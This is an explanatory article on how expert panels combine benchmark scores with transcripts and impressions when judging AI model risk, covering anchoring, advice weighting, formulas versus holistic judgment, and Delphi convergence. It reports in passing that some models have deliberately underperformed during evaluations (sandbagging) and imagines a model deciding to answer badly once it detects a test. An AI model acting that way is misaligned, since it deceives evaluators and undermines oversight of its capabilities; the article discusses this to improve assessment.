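# How mixed expert panels weigh quantitative scores against qualitative judgment in AI assessment

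## What a panel does with a score

AI developers, governments and outside auditors ask experts to judge whether an AI model is safe enough to release or use. Experts from different fields or roles who must reach one verdict, or one set of estimates, form a mixed panel. Some of their evidence is numerical, such as test results and risk estimates. The rest has no natural scale and includes transcripts of conversations with the model, case descriptions, first-hand impressions and arguments about how harm could occur. No agreed formula converts transcripts into numbers, so the verdict can depend on how much weight the members give them.

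In a hypothetical case, seven assessors (three machine-learning engineers, two biologists, an ethicist and a risk analyst) must decide whether a new model could help an untrained person carry out harmful laboratory work. They receive a benchmark score of 82%, transcripts of testers asking the model for help, and written impressions from two outside virologists. One virologist was alarmed. The other found the model fluent but thought a novice would miss its mistakes. The developer's policy calls for extra safeguards on any model that scores 80% or more.

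The 82% is a score, meaning any number that a panel receives as evidence. It comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. For the invented panel, the phenomenon is the ability to help a novice, the task is 500 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, and the metric is the share of right answers, here 410 out of 500.

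Another 500 questions of the same sort would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error of a proportion p over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.82 × 0.18/500), or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 79% to 85%, which includes the 80% line. Panels will often have to calculate this themselves, because only 16.0% of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

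The transcripts and the virologists' notes are qualitative evidence, meaning they have no natural scale. People often base claims about what a model can do on personal impressions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that an advantage of public benchmarks is that other people can rerun them and check the result. According to the same paper, AI researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, a habit that matters for panels.

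The inference gap is the distance between what a test measures and the real-world outcome the panel must judge. In the invented case, the test measures whether a model can choose the right option on a screen, while the panel must judge whether it can get a novice through weeks of practical work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on general-purpose AI, calls much the same problem the "evaluation gap". In one study it cites, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Scores can be too high because models take shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. They can also be too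 low because models underperform during evaluation, as some have in experiments, a pattern called sandbagging.

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the top scores bunch together well below the ceiling, perhaps at 40%, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may spread the scores out again. By the paper's index, nearly half of 60 language benchmarks are saturated.

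That share probably depends a good deal on how one estimates noise. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth model divided by the standard error of that gap. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues compute the error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. On a 500-question benchmark with 82% in first place and 79% in fifth, the index is 0.94 (very high saturation). With the full 500 questions in the formula, it would be 0.24 (low). When they tried the full number across their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same grade on the five-grade scale, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little.

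### The path of a score

Developers usually select the scores that assessors see. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compared Indian models with the leading foreign ones, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had published no scores on two older tests where the Indian models did best. Saturation is one likely reason for such a gap, but cost, strategy and market positioning are others, and a reader cannot always tell which applies. Developers also run internal evaluations whose results outsiders may never see.

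Next, the panel is shown the 82%, either alone, with its interval, or beside the 74% scored by the developer's previous model. The panel may see it before or after the transcripts. Each assessor then forms a private judgment. Suppose each of the seven writes down a probability that the model could enable a novice to complete the work.

The members may then exchange views. In deliberation, they exchange reasons before they settle their verdicts. They can also exchange only figures, or send everything through an organiser who removes the names, as in a Delphi study. Aggregation combines the seven views into one. If the members' probabilities are 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 45 and 70%, the mean is 30% and the median is 20%, so a rule that requires safeguards from 25% upwards applies if the panel uses the mean but not if it uses the median. Taking the median is an example of mechanical combination, which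 follows a fixed rule. A chair who listens to everyone and then states a conclusion uses holistic judgment.

A verdict about danger does not determine the response, so deciding what to do is a separate step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models without waiting for further testing, because they could not rule out that it would show a dangerous capability.

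### Too much weight and too little

A number can dominate a verdict through anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate toward it, whether or not the number is informative. The 82% is a share of questions, while the panel wants a probability of harm. Because both are percentages, an assessor who has just read "82%" may estimate the probability of harm at 60% when the transcripts alone would have suggested 35%. This can happen even when assessors know that the two percentages measure different things.

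A number can also dominate because a rule gives it that role. A threshold is a level, of a score or of a described capability, at which a decision is supposed to change. Under the invented developer's policy, a score of 82% requires the safeguards regardless of what is in the transcripts. This may be right, because a threshold that everyone knew beforehand is harder to argue away when a launch date is close. It works badly when the measurement is too imprecise to tell which side of the threshold the score is on, as here, where the 80% threshold is inside the score's interval.

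Most frontier developers have avoided relying so heavily on one score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve safety frameworks, in which developers of the most capable models say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Two of them, from xAI and Magic, tie thresholds to benchmark scores. OpenAI's framework describes its "High" level in words, as a capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. Somebody must then weigh scores against other evidence to judge whether a model fits that description.

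Third, a score may dominate because it is the only item that is easy to compare. Anyone can see that 82 is eight more than 74, but it takes work to say how much more alarming one folder of transcripts is than another. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested the effect in 21 experiments. In one, 2,000 online participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay with the firm. Participants could see what each verbal label meant in figures ("almost certain" was 95%), so words and numbers carried the same information.

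| What participants saw as a number | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
| --- | --- |
| Both qualities | 27.9% |
| Neither quality | 32.7% |
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

The top two rows do not differ significantly. Choices shifted when one quality appeared as a number and the other in words, as is normal in a panel's evidence folder. Chang and colleagues attribute the shift to ease of comparison, and they found it weaker among people who feel less comfortable with numbers. The engineers on the invented panel may therefore be more prone to it than the ethicist, though this is a guess. The participants, most of them online, chose alone between two options, and none had to defend the choice to a colleague from another field.

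A panel can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a valid score. The two biologists would do this if they set the score aside because the transcripts struck them as clumsy, even though careful trials had already shown that models above 80% on this benchmark help novices. Psychologists have studied a similar mistake in people who receive advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that respondents tended to put more weight on their own opinion than on the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* gives two possible explanations: people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, and they anchor on their own first estimate. If the second explanation is right, anchoring can make people either neglect a number or follow it, depending on whether they saw it before or after making their own estimate.

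### Measuring the weight of a number

Asking assessors how much a score influenced them is unlikely to give a conclusive answer, so researchers study the verdicts. They randomly vary or withhold the score, compare verdicts from before and after assessors see it, or use statistics to relate a large set of verdicts to the evidence behind them.

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), worked out a method for varying the number. One group estimated a set of uncertain quantities with no anchor. Other participants first judged whether the true value was higher or lower than a given number, and then made their own estimates. The given numbers were the 15th and 85th percentiles of the first group's answers, low and high but not absurd. The resulting measure is the anchoring index:

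anchoring index = (mean estimate after high anchor − mean estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If assessors who have seen 10% give a mean estimate of 22%, and assessors who have seen 60% give a mean of 42%, the anchoring index is (42 − 22)/(60 − 10) = 0.40. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the mean estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Jacowitz and Kahneman used medians instead of means, which keeps one extreme answer from distorting the result.

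Their average index was 0.49. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, obtained 0.61 from players of a mobile prediction game, but the hints in that game were mostly true. Players predicting a flight time, for instance, saw either the longest or the shortest flight of the past ten days. Moving somewhat towards a true and relevant fact is sensible, so the 0.61 doesn't measure bias alone. An index for a benchmark score would have the same ambiguity. The index also describes groups better than individuals. Weber and Röseler argue in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* that individuals' scores are unreliable in most experiments. An organiser could withhold the 82% from three of the seven assessors until they had written down a first verdict, but would need many such panels to draw much from the comparison.

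Before-and-after comparison needs no second group. Its usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An assessor who starts at 30%, hears a colleague say 50% and ends at 36% has moved 6 of the 20 points between the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.30. The weight is 0 if the assessor ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. People overshoot the advice in about 6% of cases, according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, and researchers commonly count those cases as 1.

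*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that experiments typically report a mean weight of about 0.3. A weight of 0.5 would produce more accurate judgments if the adviser and the person receiving the advice are equally well informed and their errors are independent. The mean can mislead, however, because very different panels can have almost the same mean. If two of the seven assessors adopted the advice completely and five ignored it, the mean would be 0.29, almost the same as if all seven had moved three-tenths of the way.

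The source of a figure also affects how much weight people give it. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimated how likely patients with advanced cancer were to die soon, then revised their estimates after advice. On average, they gave the advice a weight of 0.44 when it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when it came from another clinician. The standard deviations were 0.36 and 0.33, so the weight varied far more between individual clinicians than between the two sources.

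Weight of advice can be used only when the advice is on the same scale as the estimate. It suits a colleague's risk figure or a probability of harm derived from the benchmark, but not the raw 82% score.

Regression can handle evidence on different scales. A researcher collects the verdicts of many panels, has raters grade the transcripts and the expert impressions, and fits an equation that predicts the verdict from those grades and the benchmark score. If the coefficient on the benchmark score is 0.5, a model that scores ten points higher receives a risk estimate five points higher, given equal grades for the transcripts and impressions. Seven verdicts on one model cannot show the effect of the score, because all seven assessors saw the same 82%. Even with many panels, the estimates are imprecise if the models with high scores are also the ones with alarming transcripts, because the two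 effects are then hard to separate. Grading also discards much of the useful detail in the transcripts.

None of these measures shows how much weight a score deserved. To estimate that, a researcher has to fit the same equation to actual outcomes. If the score's coefficient were 0.5 for the verdicts and 0.2 for the outcomes, the panels would have relied on the score too heavily. Doctors who predict survival eventually learn the outcomes, but a panel on catastrophic misuse almost never does, and any safeguards it recommends will change the outcome it was trying to predict.

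## How one assessor combines a score with other evidence

Researchers can work around the lack of outcomes by showing people a number that deserves no weight. If estimates still move towards it, the information in the number can't be the reason. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 65 gave much higher estimates than those who saw 10, and paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

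A number can sway the judgment of people who know the field, as panel members are supposed to. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) took estate agents and students round a house and asked them to value it. Everyone received a thick packet of information about the property, in which the researchers varied the listing price from about 12% below a professional appraisal to about 12% above it. The agents' valuations followed the listing price almost as closely as the students' did, though few agents named it among their main considerations.

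*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) went further by giving legal professionals numbers that were presented as random. Englich (2006) describes the set-up in *Blind or Biased?*. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a clear note that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and passed sentence. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice that the researchers had loaded. Of these lawyers, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

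The anchoring index puts these results on one scale.

| Participants | Low and high number | Typical estimates | Anchoring index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel of fortune | 10%, 65% | 25%, 45% | 0.36 |
| Estate agents | $65,900, $83,900 | $67,811, $75,190 | 0.41 |
| Students valuing the same house | $65,900, $83,900 | $63,571, $72,196 | 0.48 |
| Judges and prosecutors, random demand | 3, 9 months | about 4, 6 months | about 0.33 |
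| Junior lawyers, dice | 3, 9 months | 5.3, 7.8 months | 0.42 |

The indices are oddly close together, given that a listing price is informative about a house but a dice roll is not informative about a shoplifter. Small samples may partly explain this. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, lists 39 participants for the random-demand experiment and 52 for the dice experiment. With 39 participants, the 95% interval around the effect barely excludes zero.

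Larger studies confirm that anchoring exists but give less support to the idea that any number will produce it. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. Seeing a number moved awards and sentences by 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing none, though there were some signs of publication bias. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015), Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Both a cap on damages and a plaintiff's mention of an award seen on a court TV show led judges to award more.

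Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effect sizes for *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the widest review. Estimates made after high and low anchors differed by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the difference remained large after they corrected for extensive publication bias. But effects were smaller, or absent, when the anchor was random or measured something different from what people had to estimate. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, also found smaller effects for anchors that carried less information about the answer. People who felt they knew more about the subject were less susceptible.

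For the invented panel, this makes the raw 82% less of a worry, because it does not measure the probability of harm. If the developer's cover letter put that probability at 5%, it would probably influence the panel more, since the figure is on the right scale and comes from people who should be well informed, even though it might be little more than a guess.

### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too early. In one demonstration, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same figures in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few figures and then didn't adjust upward enough. An assessor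 might likewise start from 82%, reason that laboratory work is harder than multiple choice, and come down only to 60% because that already sounds plausible.

If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too early, hurrying them should make it worse. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no such effect. The test is hard to run, though. In the study on river lengths, people with a time limit finished in less than half the time the others took but reported feeling no more hurried. The metastudy did find stronger anchoring when people had to keep something else in mind (cognitive load), and its results fit adjustment better than most rival explanations.

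One of those rival explanations is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that comparing a quantity with a number reminds people of facts that fit the number, which are still in mind when they make their estimate. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment that seems to fit this explanation. Students were asked whether the average textbook in the campus bookstore cost more or less than $7,163.52. They all knew the figure was absurd but still gave higher estimates than students who had never seen it, perhaps because rejecting it had made them think of the most expensive books they knew.

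Selective recall would be a problem for a panel because the score would distort how assessors read everything else. An assessor who had just seen a score of 82% would notice the competent passages in the transcripts and skim the blunders. However, the evidence for selective recall has weakened. Röseler and colleagues consider the selective-recall model falsified, and the metastudy's results do not fit it well.

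Frederick and Mochon have suggested that the distortion comes later, when people translate an impression into a number. In an experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues recount, people who had first estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight. The earlier estimate did not affect their estimates of the giraffe's height or of how many grand pianos would balance it. They seem to have pictured the same giraffe but given it a lower weight in pounds. Bystranowski and colleagues cite similar research on courts, in which a larger claim for damages raised the award without changing how badly people thought the plaintiff had been hurt.

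No single explanation covers all the results, and the remedy depends on which is right. If seeing the score changes how people read the transcripts, they should read the transcripts first. If it affects only how they turn their judgment into a number, the order matters less, and a panel might do better to ask whether the new model is more dangerous than the previous one instead of asking for a percentage. The unit can matter too. Judges in Rachlinski and colleagues' experiments imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years.

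### How far a score should move a judgment

A good benchmark score should shift an assessor's judgment somewhat, as should the true hints in Yasseri and Reher's game, so a shift alone doesn't prove bias. Bystranowski and colleagues point out that even a plaintiff's demand may carry information about the injury.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an assessor should move. In terms of odds, it is

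odds after the score = odds before × (chance of such a score if the model is dangerous / chance of such a score if it is not)

Suppose that, from the transcripts alone, an assessor puts the probability that a model can help a novice at 35%, which is odds of 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. The model then scores above 80% on a benchmark where 70% of models able to help a novice score that high, as do 35% of other models. The score is twice as likely if the model can help a novice, so it doubles the odds to 1.08 and raises the probability to 52%. On a nearly saturated benchmark, the two shares might be 90% and 85%, and the same score should then raise the probability only from 35% to 36%.

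Panels rarely know those shares, which is the main reason it is so hard to tell a biased assessor from a well-informed one. The ratio must also measure only what the score adds to the transcripts. If both reflect the same fluency with textbook biology, an assessor who treats them as separate evidence counts that fluency twice. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people are more confident when their evidence all points the same way, even though overlapping sources predict less accurately than independent ones.

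Their paper also describes the opposite mistake, in which people ignore a good number because of a story. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some were told that 70 of the 100 were engineers, others that only 30 were. Without a sketch, people correctly used these figures, giving probabilities of 70% and 30% that a person was an engineer. Then they read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and motivation who was well liked by his colleagues. Nothing in the sketch separates engineers from lawyers, but both groups now put the probability that Dick was an engineer at 50%. A vivid but uninformative transcript could likewise lead an assessor to ignore the known rate at which models of this kind have turned out to be dangerous.

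In another experiment in the paper, participants read a description of a student teacher's practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were just as extreme as the ratings, although one lesson is weak evidence of later ability. If the correlation between a test and an outcome is r, the best linear prediction of the outcome is r times the test result, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. If a model scores two standard deviations above average on the benchmark, and the benchmark's correlation with success in helping novices is 0.4, the model's predicted helpfulness is 0.8 standard deviations above average. An assessor who infers exceptional danger from an exceptional score has treated the correlation as 1.

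Assessors may also misjudge the risk of harm that requires several steps. Tversky and Kahneman report that people overestimate the chance that a chain of events will succeed, apparently because they start from the chance of a single event. A novice with a 90% chance of getting through each of seven independent stages has only a 48% chance of completing them all. When there are many separate routes to harm, people underestimate the chance that at least one will work, and an assessor can make both mistakes about the same model.

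### What is easy to compare, and whom people trust

A number that nobody doubts may have no influence if people can't tell whether it is high. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 and $27. Almost nobody knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number had little effect on people who saw only one, while anyone can see that a cover is torn. People who saw both could easily compare the number of entries, and they offered more for the torn dictionary.

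The same thing could happen with the 82%. Alone, it may mean little to the ethicist, who doesn't know what a typical model scores. Next to the previous model's 74%, it becomes an eight-point jump, and the ethicist is likely to give it more weight, as people did with numbers when choosing between engineers in Chang and colleagues' study. Comparing the dictionaries improved the decision because a dictionary is useful for its entries. Comparing benchmark scores helps only if eight points make a difference to a novice in a laboratory. An organiser who provides last year's score should probably provide last year's transcripts as well, so that assessors can compare both kinds of evidence.

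A number may also come from a formula or a model, as when software turns several test results into an estimated probability of harm. How people treat such estimates depends a lot on the circumstances. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants and a statistical model both forecast outcomes such as the later success of business students. The participants then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were much less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human.

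Logg, Minson and Moore found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave participants identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This fits the trial described earlier, in which clinicians gave more weight to an algorithm's prognosis than to a colleague's.

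The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants mostly saw no record of the algorithm's errors, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also fairly willing to use the model before they had seen it perform. Aversion grows once people have seen errors. It is also stronger when the alternative is their own judgment rather than a stranger's, and when they are experts. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

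On the invented panel, the machine-learning engineers have probably seen many benchmarks fail and may discount an automated estimate too heavily. The biologists and the ethicist may never have seen a benchmark fail and may trust the estimate too much. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI evaluation panels, so this is a guess based on other fields.

### The case for a formula

Anchoring and evaluability concern the weight that an assessor gives one piece of evidence. Research on how an assessor should combine the pieces favours formulas more than most experts would like. Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions of outcomes such as success in training and reoffending on parole with those of a simple statistical rule. The rule did at least as well in nearly all of them.

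Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) brought together 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Mechanical combination was clearly more accurate in 63, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the experts were more accurate in 8. The average advantage of mechanical combination was modest, at around 10%, and hardly depended on the experts' experience. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) found a bigger gap in hiring, where people and formulas combined the same information about candidates. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with later job performance and people's predictions 0.28, though this comparison drew on few studies.

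Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula often doesn't need carefully chosen weights. He called a linear model improper if its weights do not come from fitting it to outcomes. The simplest kind puts every predictor on a common scale and adds them up with equal weights. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later assessments of them, while an equal-weight sum of three facts from their applications correlated 0.48. Both figures cover only admitted students, which makes the committee and the formula look less accurate than they would across all applicants.

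Dawes also reported that an equation fitted to a judge's own past verdicts tends to predict outcomes better than the judge does. The equation uses no information that the judge lacks, but it applies the judge's usual weights every time, without the variation that comes from fatigue, mood or the previous case. For example, Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges gave different sentences depending on the order in which they saw the cases.

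For a panel with a benchmark and a folder of transcripts, the simplest formula is

verdict = w1 × score + w2 × coded qualitative rating

The coded rating is a grade, here from 0 to 100, that raters give the transcripts according to written criteria. In the example below, four invented models later go through a trial that measures how many novices complete a harmless practice task with the model's help. One assessor always gives the benchmark score and the coded rating a weight of 0.5 each. Another gives the benchmark 0.8 and the rating 0.2 for models A and C, where the benchmark seemed more impressive that day, and reverses these weights for B and D. The second assessor's weights also average 0.5 each across the four models.

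| Model | Score | Coded rating | Trial result | Verdict, fixed weights | Verdict, shifting weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 40 | 58 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 62 | 60 | 48 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 47 | 50 | 38 |
| Average error | | | | 2.0 | 9.75 |

The shifting weights ranked A first, but B was the most helpful model and A was third. Even somewhat wrong fixed weights would have done better. For example, weights of 0.6 for the score and 0.4 for the rating give an average error of 5.25.

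The example favors the formula because its trial results lie close to the equal-weight line. The effect of inconsistent weighting, however, follows from the arithmetic. If the two weights add up to 1 and an assessor gives the score d too much weight, the verdict shifts by d × (score − rating). This shift is 0.3 × 40, or 12 points, for model A, and zero for a model whose score and rating agree. Inconsistent weighting therefore distorts the verdict most when the benchmark and transcript evidence differ most, which is also when panel members have the most to disagree about.

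The formula contains a qualitative term, which people tend to forget when they argue about "numbers or judgment". That phrase confuses the type of evidence with the way someone combines it. A chair who forms an overall impression from six benchmark scores is making a holistic judgment from numbers alone. Two raters combine qualitative evidence mechanically when they independently mark each transcript for whether the model supplied a missing step, caught the user's mistake or invented a reagent, and then add up the marks. Meehl's argument was about how to combine evidence, so it doesn't require a panel to throw away the transcripts, and experts are often the best people to mark them.

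Experts are less reliable at knowing when to trust their overall impression. Tversky and Kahneman observed that psychologists often felt confident in their selection interviews even though they knew the research showing that such interviews predict poorly. In Grove and colleagues' review, the experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview. Rich first-hand material seems to raise an expert's confidence more than their accuracy, and talking to a model for an afternoon may well do the same.

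A weighted sum can understate danger because a low score can cancel out an alarming rating. A model that scores 20 on the benchmark and 95 on the coded transcripts gets 57.5 with equal weights, slightly less than model A. If the raters are right, that result is wrong, because one working route to harm is enough to make a model dangerous. A panel can avoid this problem and still combine the evidence mechanically, for example by triggering safeguards whenever the score is above 80 or the rating is above 70.

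### Broken legs

Meehl himself described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible will overrule the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

The broken-leg example persuades because a broken leg is rare, anyone can check it, and it settles the question almost alone, without a long chain of reasoning. Most of the reasons experts give for departing from a formula are much weaker. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for service workers. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations, and some must have known things about applicants that the test did not measure. Yet the managers who overruled it more often ended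 up with employees who left sooner, so they appear to have seen strong reasons for an exception where there were none.

In AI assessment, the genuine cases would include proof that the benchmark's questions and answers were in the model's training data, which would make the 82% nearly worthless whatever weight the formula gives it. They would also include a transcript from a low-scoring model that contains a complete and correct procedure, checked step by step by specialists, and a record of the model working out that it was being tested and deciding to answer badly. An assessor's feeling that the model "doesn't really understand" biology would not qualify. The feeling may be correct, but nobody else can check it, and an assessor could have it about almost any model. It belongs in the coded rating, where it can influence the result without determining it.

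AI assessment probably produces more genuine exceptions to a scoring formula than hiring or parole does. Job applicants and prisoners resemble earlier ones, but a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so assessors will more often find relevant facts that the formula leaves out. This is a good argument for allowing overrides, but it also gives assessors an excuse to override any result they dislike.

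### What a new AI model changes

In the studies where formulas outperform human judgment, the same kind of case recurs many times, someone eventually learns the outcome, and the relation between evidence and outcome stays roughly the same. Assessing a new AI model meets these conditions only partly.

Developers release models often and test each one on many benchmarks, but several versions of one model are not independent cases. A panel that reviews four models a year will need a long time to collect enough data to estimate even two weights. Outcomes are available for some questions. For example, a company can find out whether a model's code worked, and researchers can run trials in which novices attempt a harmless substitute for dangerous work. Assessors of catastrophic misuse have to rely on such substitutes, and the results may not carry over to the real task.

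The condition most in doubt is that the relationship between scores and capabilities stays stable. Once a score triggers expensive safeguards, developers have a reason to care which side of the threshold it falls on. The same model can also do more when connected to better tools, without any change in its benchmark score. Weights that fitted last year's models may be wrong for this year's, and assessors can't detect this from the formula alone.

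Kahneman and Klein came to the subject from opposite sides, but agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition is trustworthy only where the environment is regular and people have had a chance to learn from feedback. A fitted formula needs nearly the same conditions. An assessor who has never learned whether any earlier verdict on catastrophic risk was right has had no better chance than a statistician to find good weights. A lack of data for fitting a formula is therefore not a reason for experts to rely on their overall impressions.

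Dawes's more modest version, an equal-weight rule, still applies because it doesn't need outcome data. The panel only has to choose relevant evidence and know which direction each item points, which is fairly safe to assume for most capability benchmarks. Such a rule can't show that its verdicts are accurate, but it treats similar models alike and lets anyone see why one model came out worse than another. For narrow, repeated questions with measurable results, a panel has good reason to go further and rely mainly on a fitted formula. For catastrophic risks, an equal-weight rule is better suited to producing a first verdict, which assessors can then overrule for reasons that others can check.

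Saturation can cause problems even for a simple weighted average. If every recent model scores between 95% and 97%, a weight of 0.5 gives each of them about 48 points, and the score barely affects their ranking. It still helps them reach a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 60, any model with a coded rating of 25 or more will reach it, mostly because of the saturated test.

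## Delphi studies: what changes when experts see each other's numbers or reasons

Once all seven assessors, working alone, have written down a probability, the organiser can show them each other's figures, with or without the reasons behind them. The best-known procedure for this is the Delphi method. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the Air Force, developed it around 1950. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment in which experts estimated a requirement for bombs in a series of questionnaires and learned the group's opinions in between. A chart of their answers on Sustainability Methods, an online guide to research methods, shows the estimates converging.

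A typical Delphi study now runs like this:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. In the classical version, an open round comes first, in which the experts themselves say which issues matter.
2. The organiser works out the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, and sends both to everyone without names.
3. Experts whose answers lie outside that range defend them or think again. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, treated this step as crucial.
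4. Everyone answers again, and may change their estimate or keep it.
5. The organiser repeats the cycle until the answers settle down, then takes the final median or mean as the group's judgment.

Because responses are anonymous, experts can change their minds without losing face, and a professor's guess looks the same as a junior colleague's. The rounds stop when responses are stable, even if the experts still disagree. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, warn against holding more rounds to force a consensus when experts have good grounds for different forecasts. They suggest three rounds and between 5 and 20 experts with varied knowledge, though the evidence on both numbers is thin. In one experiment they review, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while in another it rose until the fourth.

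### How a median narrows the spread

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most of RAND's experiments, the experts' answers varied widely at first and the spread shrank with every round. A panel can converge this way without anyone learning anything about the subject, so convergence alone doesn't show that the experts learned from each other.

The seven probabilities from the invented panel are 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 45 and 70%. Suppose the organiser tells everyone that the median is 20% but gives no reasons, and each assessor moves halfway towards it, then does so again after the next round.

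| | Estimates (%) | Median | Interquartile range | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 45, 70 | 20 | 15 to 45 | 30 |
| After one round of feedback | 15, 17.5, 20, 20, 25, 32.5, 45 | 20 | 17.5 to 32.5 | 25 |
| After two rounds of feedback | 17.5, 18.75, 20, 20, 22.5, 26.25, 32.5 | 20 | 18.75 to 26.25 | 22.5 |

The interquartile range has shrunk from 30 points to 7.5. In general, if every expert gives the median a weight of w, the spread after k rounds of feedback is (1 − w)^k times the original. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that the seven experts broadly agree, even though they have learned no new facts about the model.

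The narrowing can also change the decision. Under a rule that requires safeguards when the panel's mean is 25% or more, the first answers trigger safeguards but the last ones do not. The high estimates started further from the median than the low ones, so the mean fell towards the median as the estimates converged.

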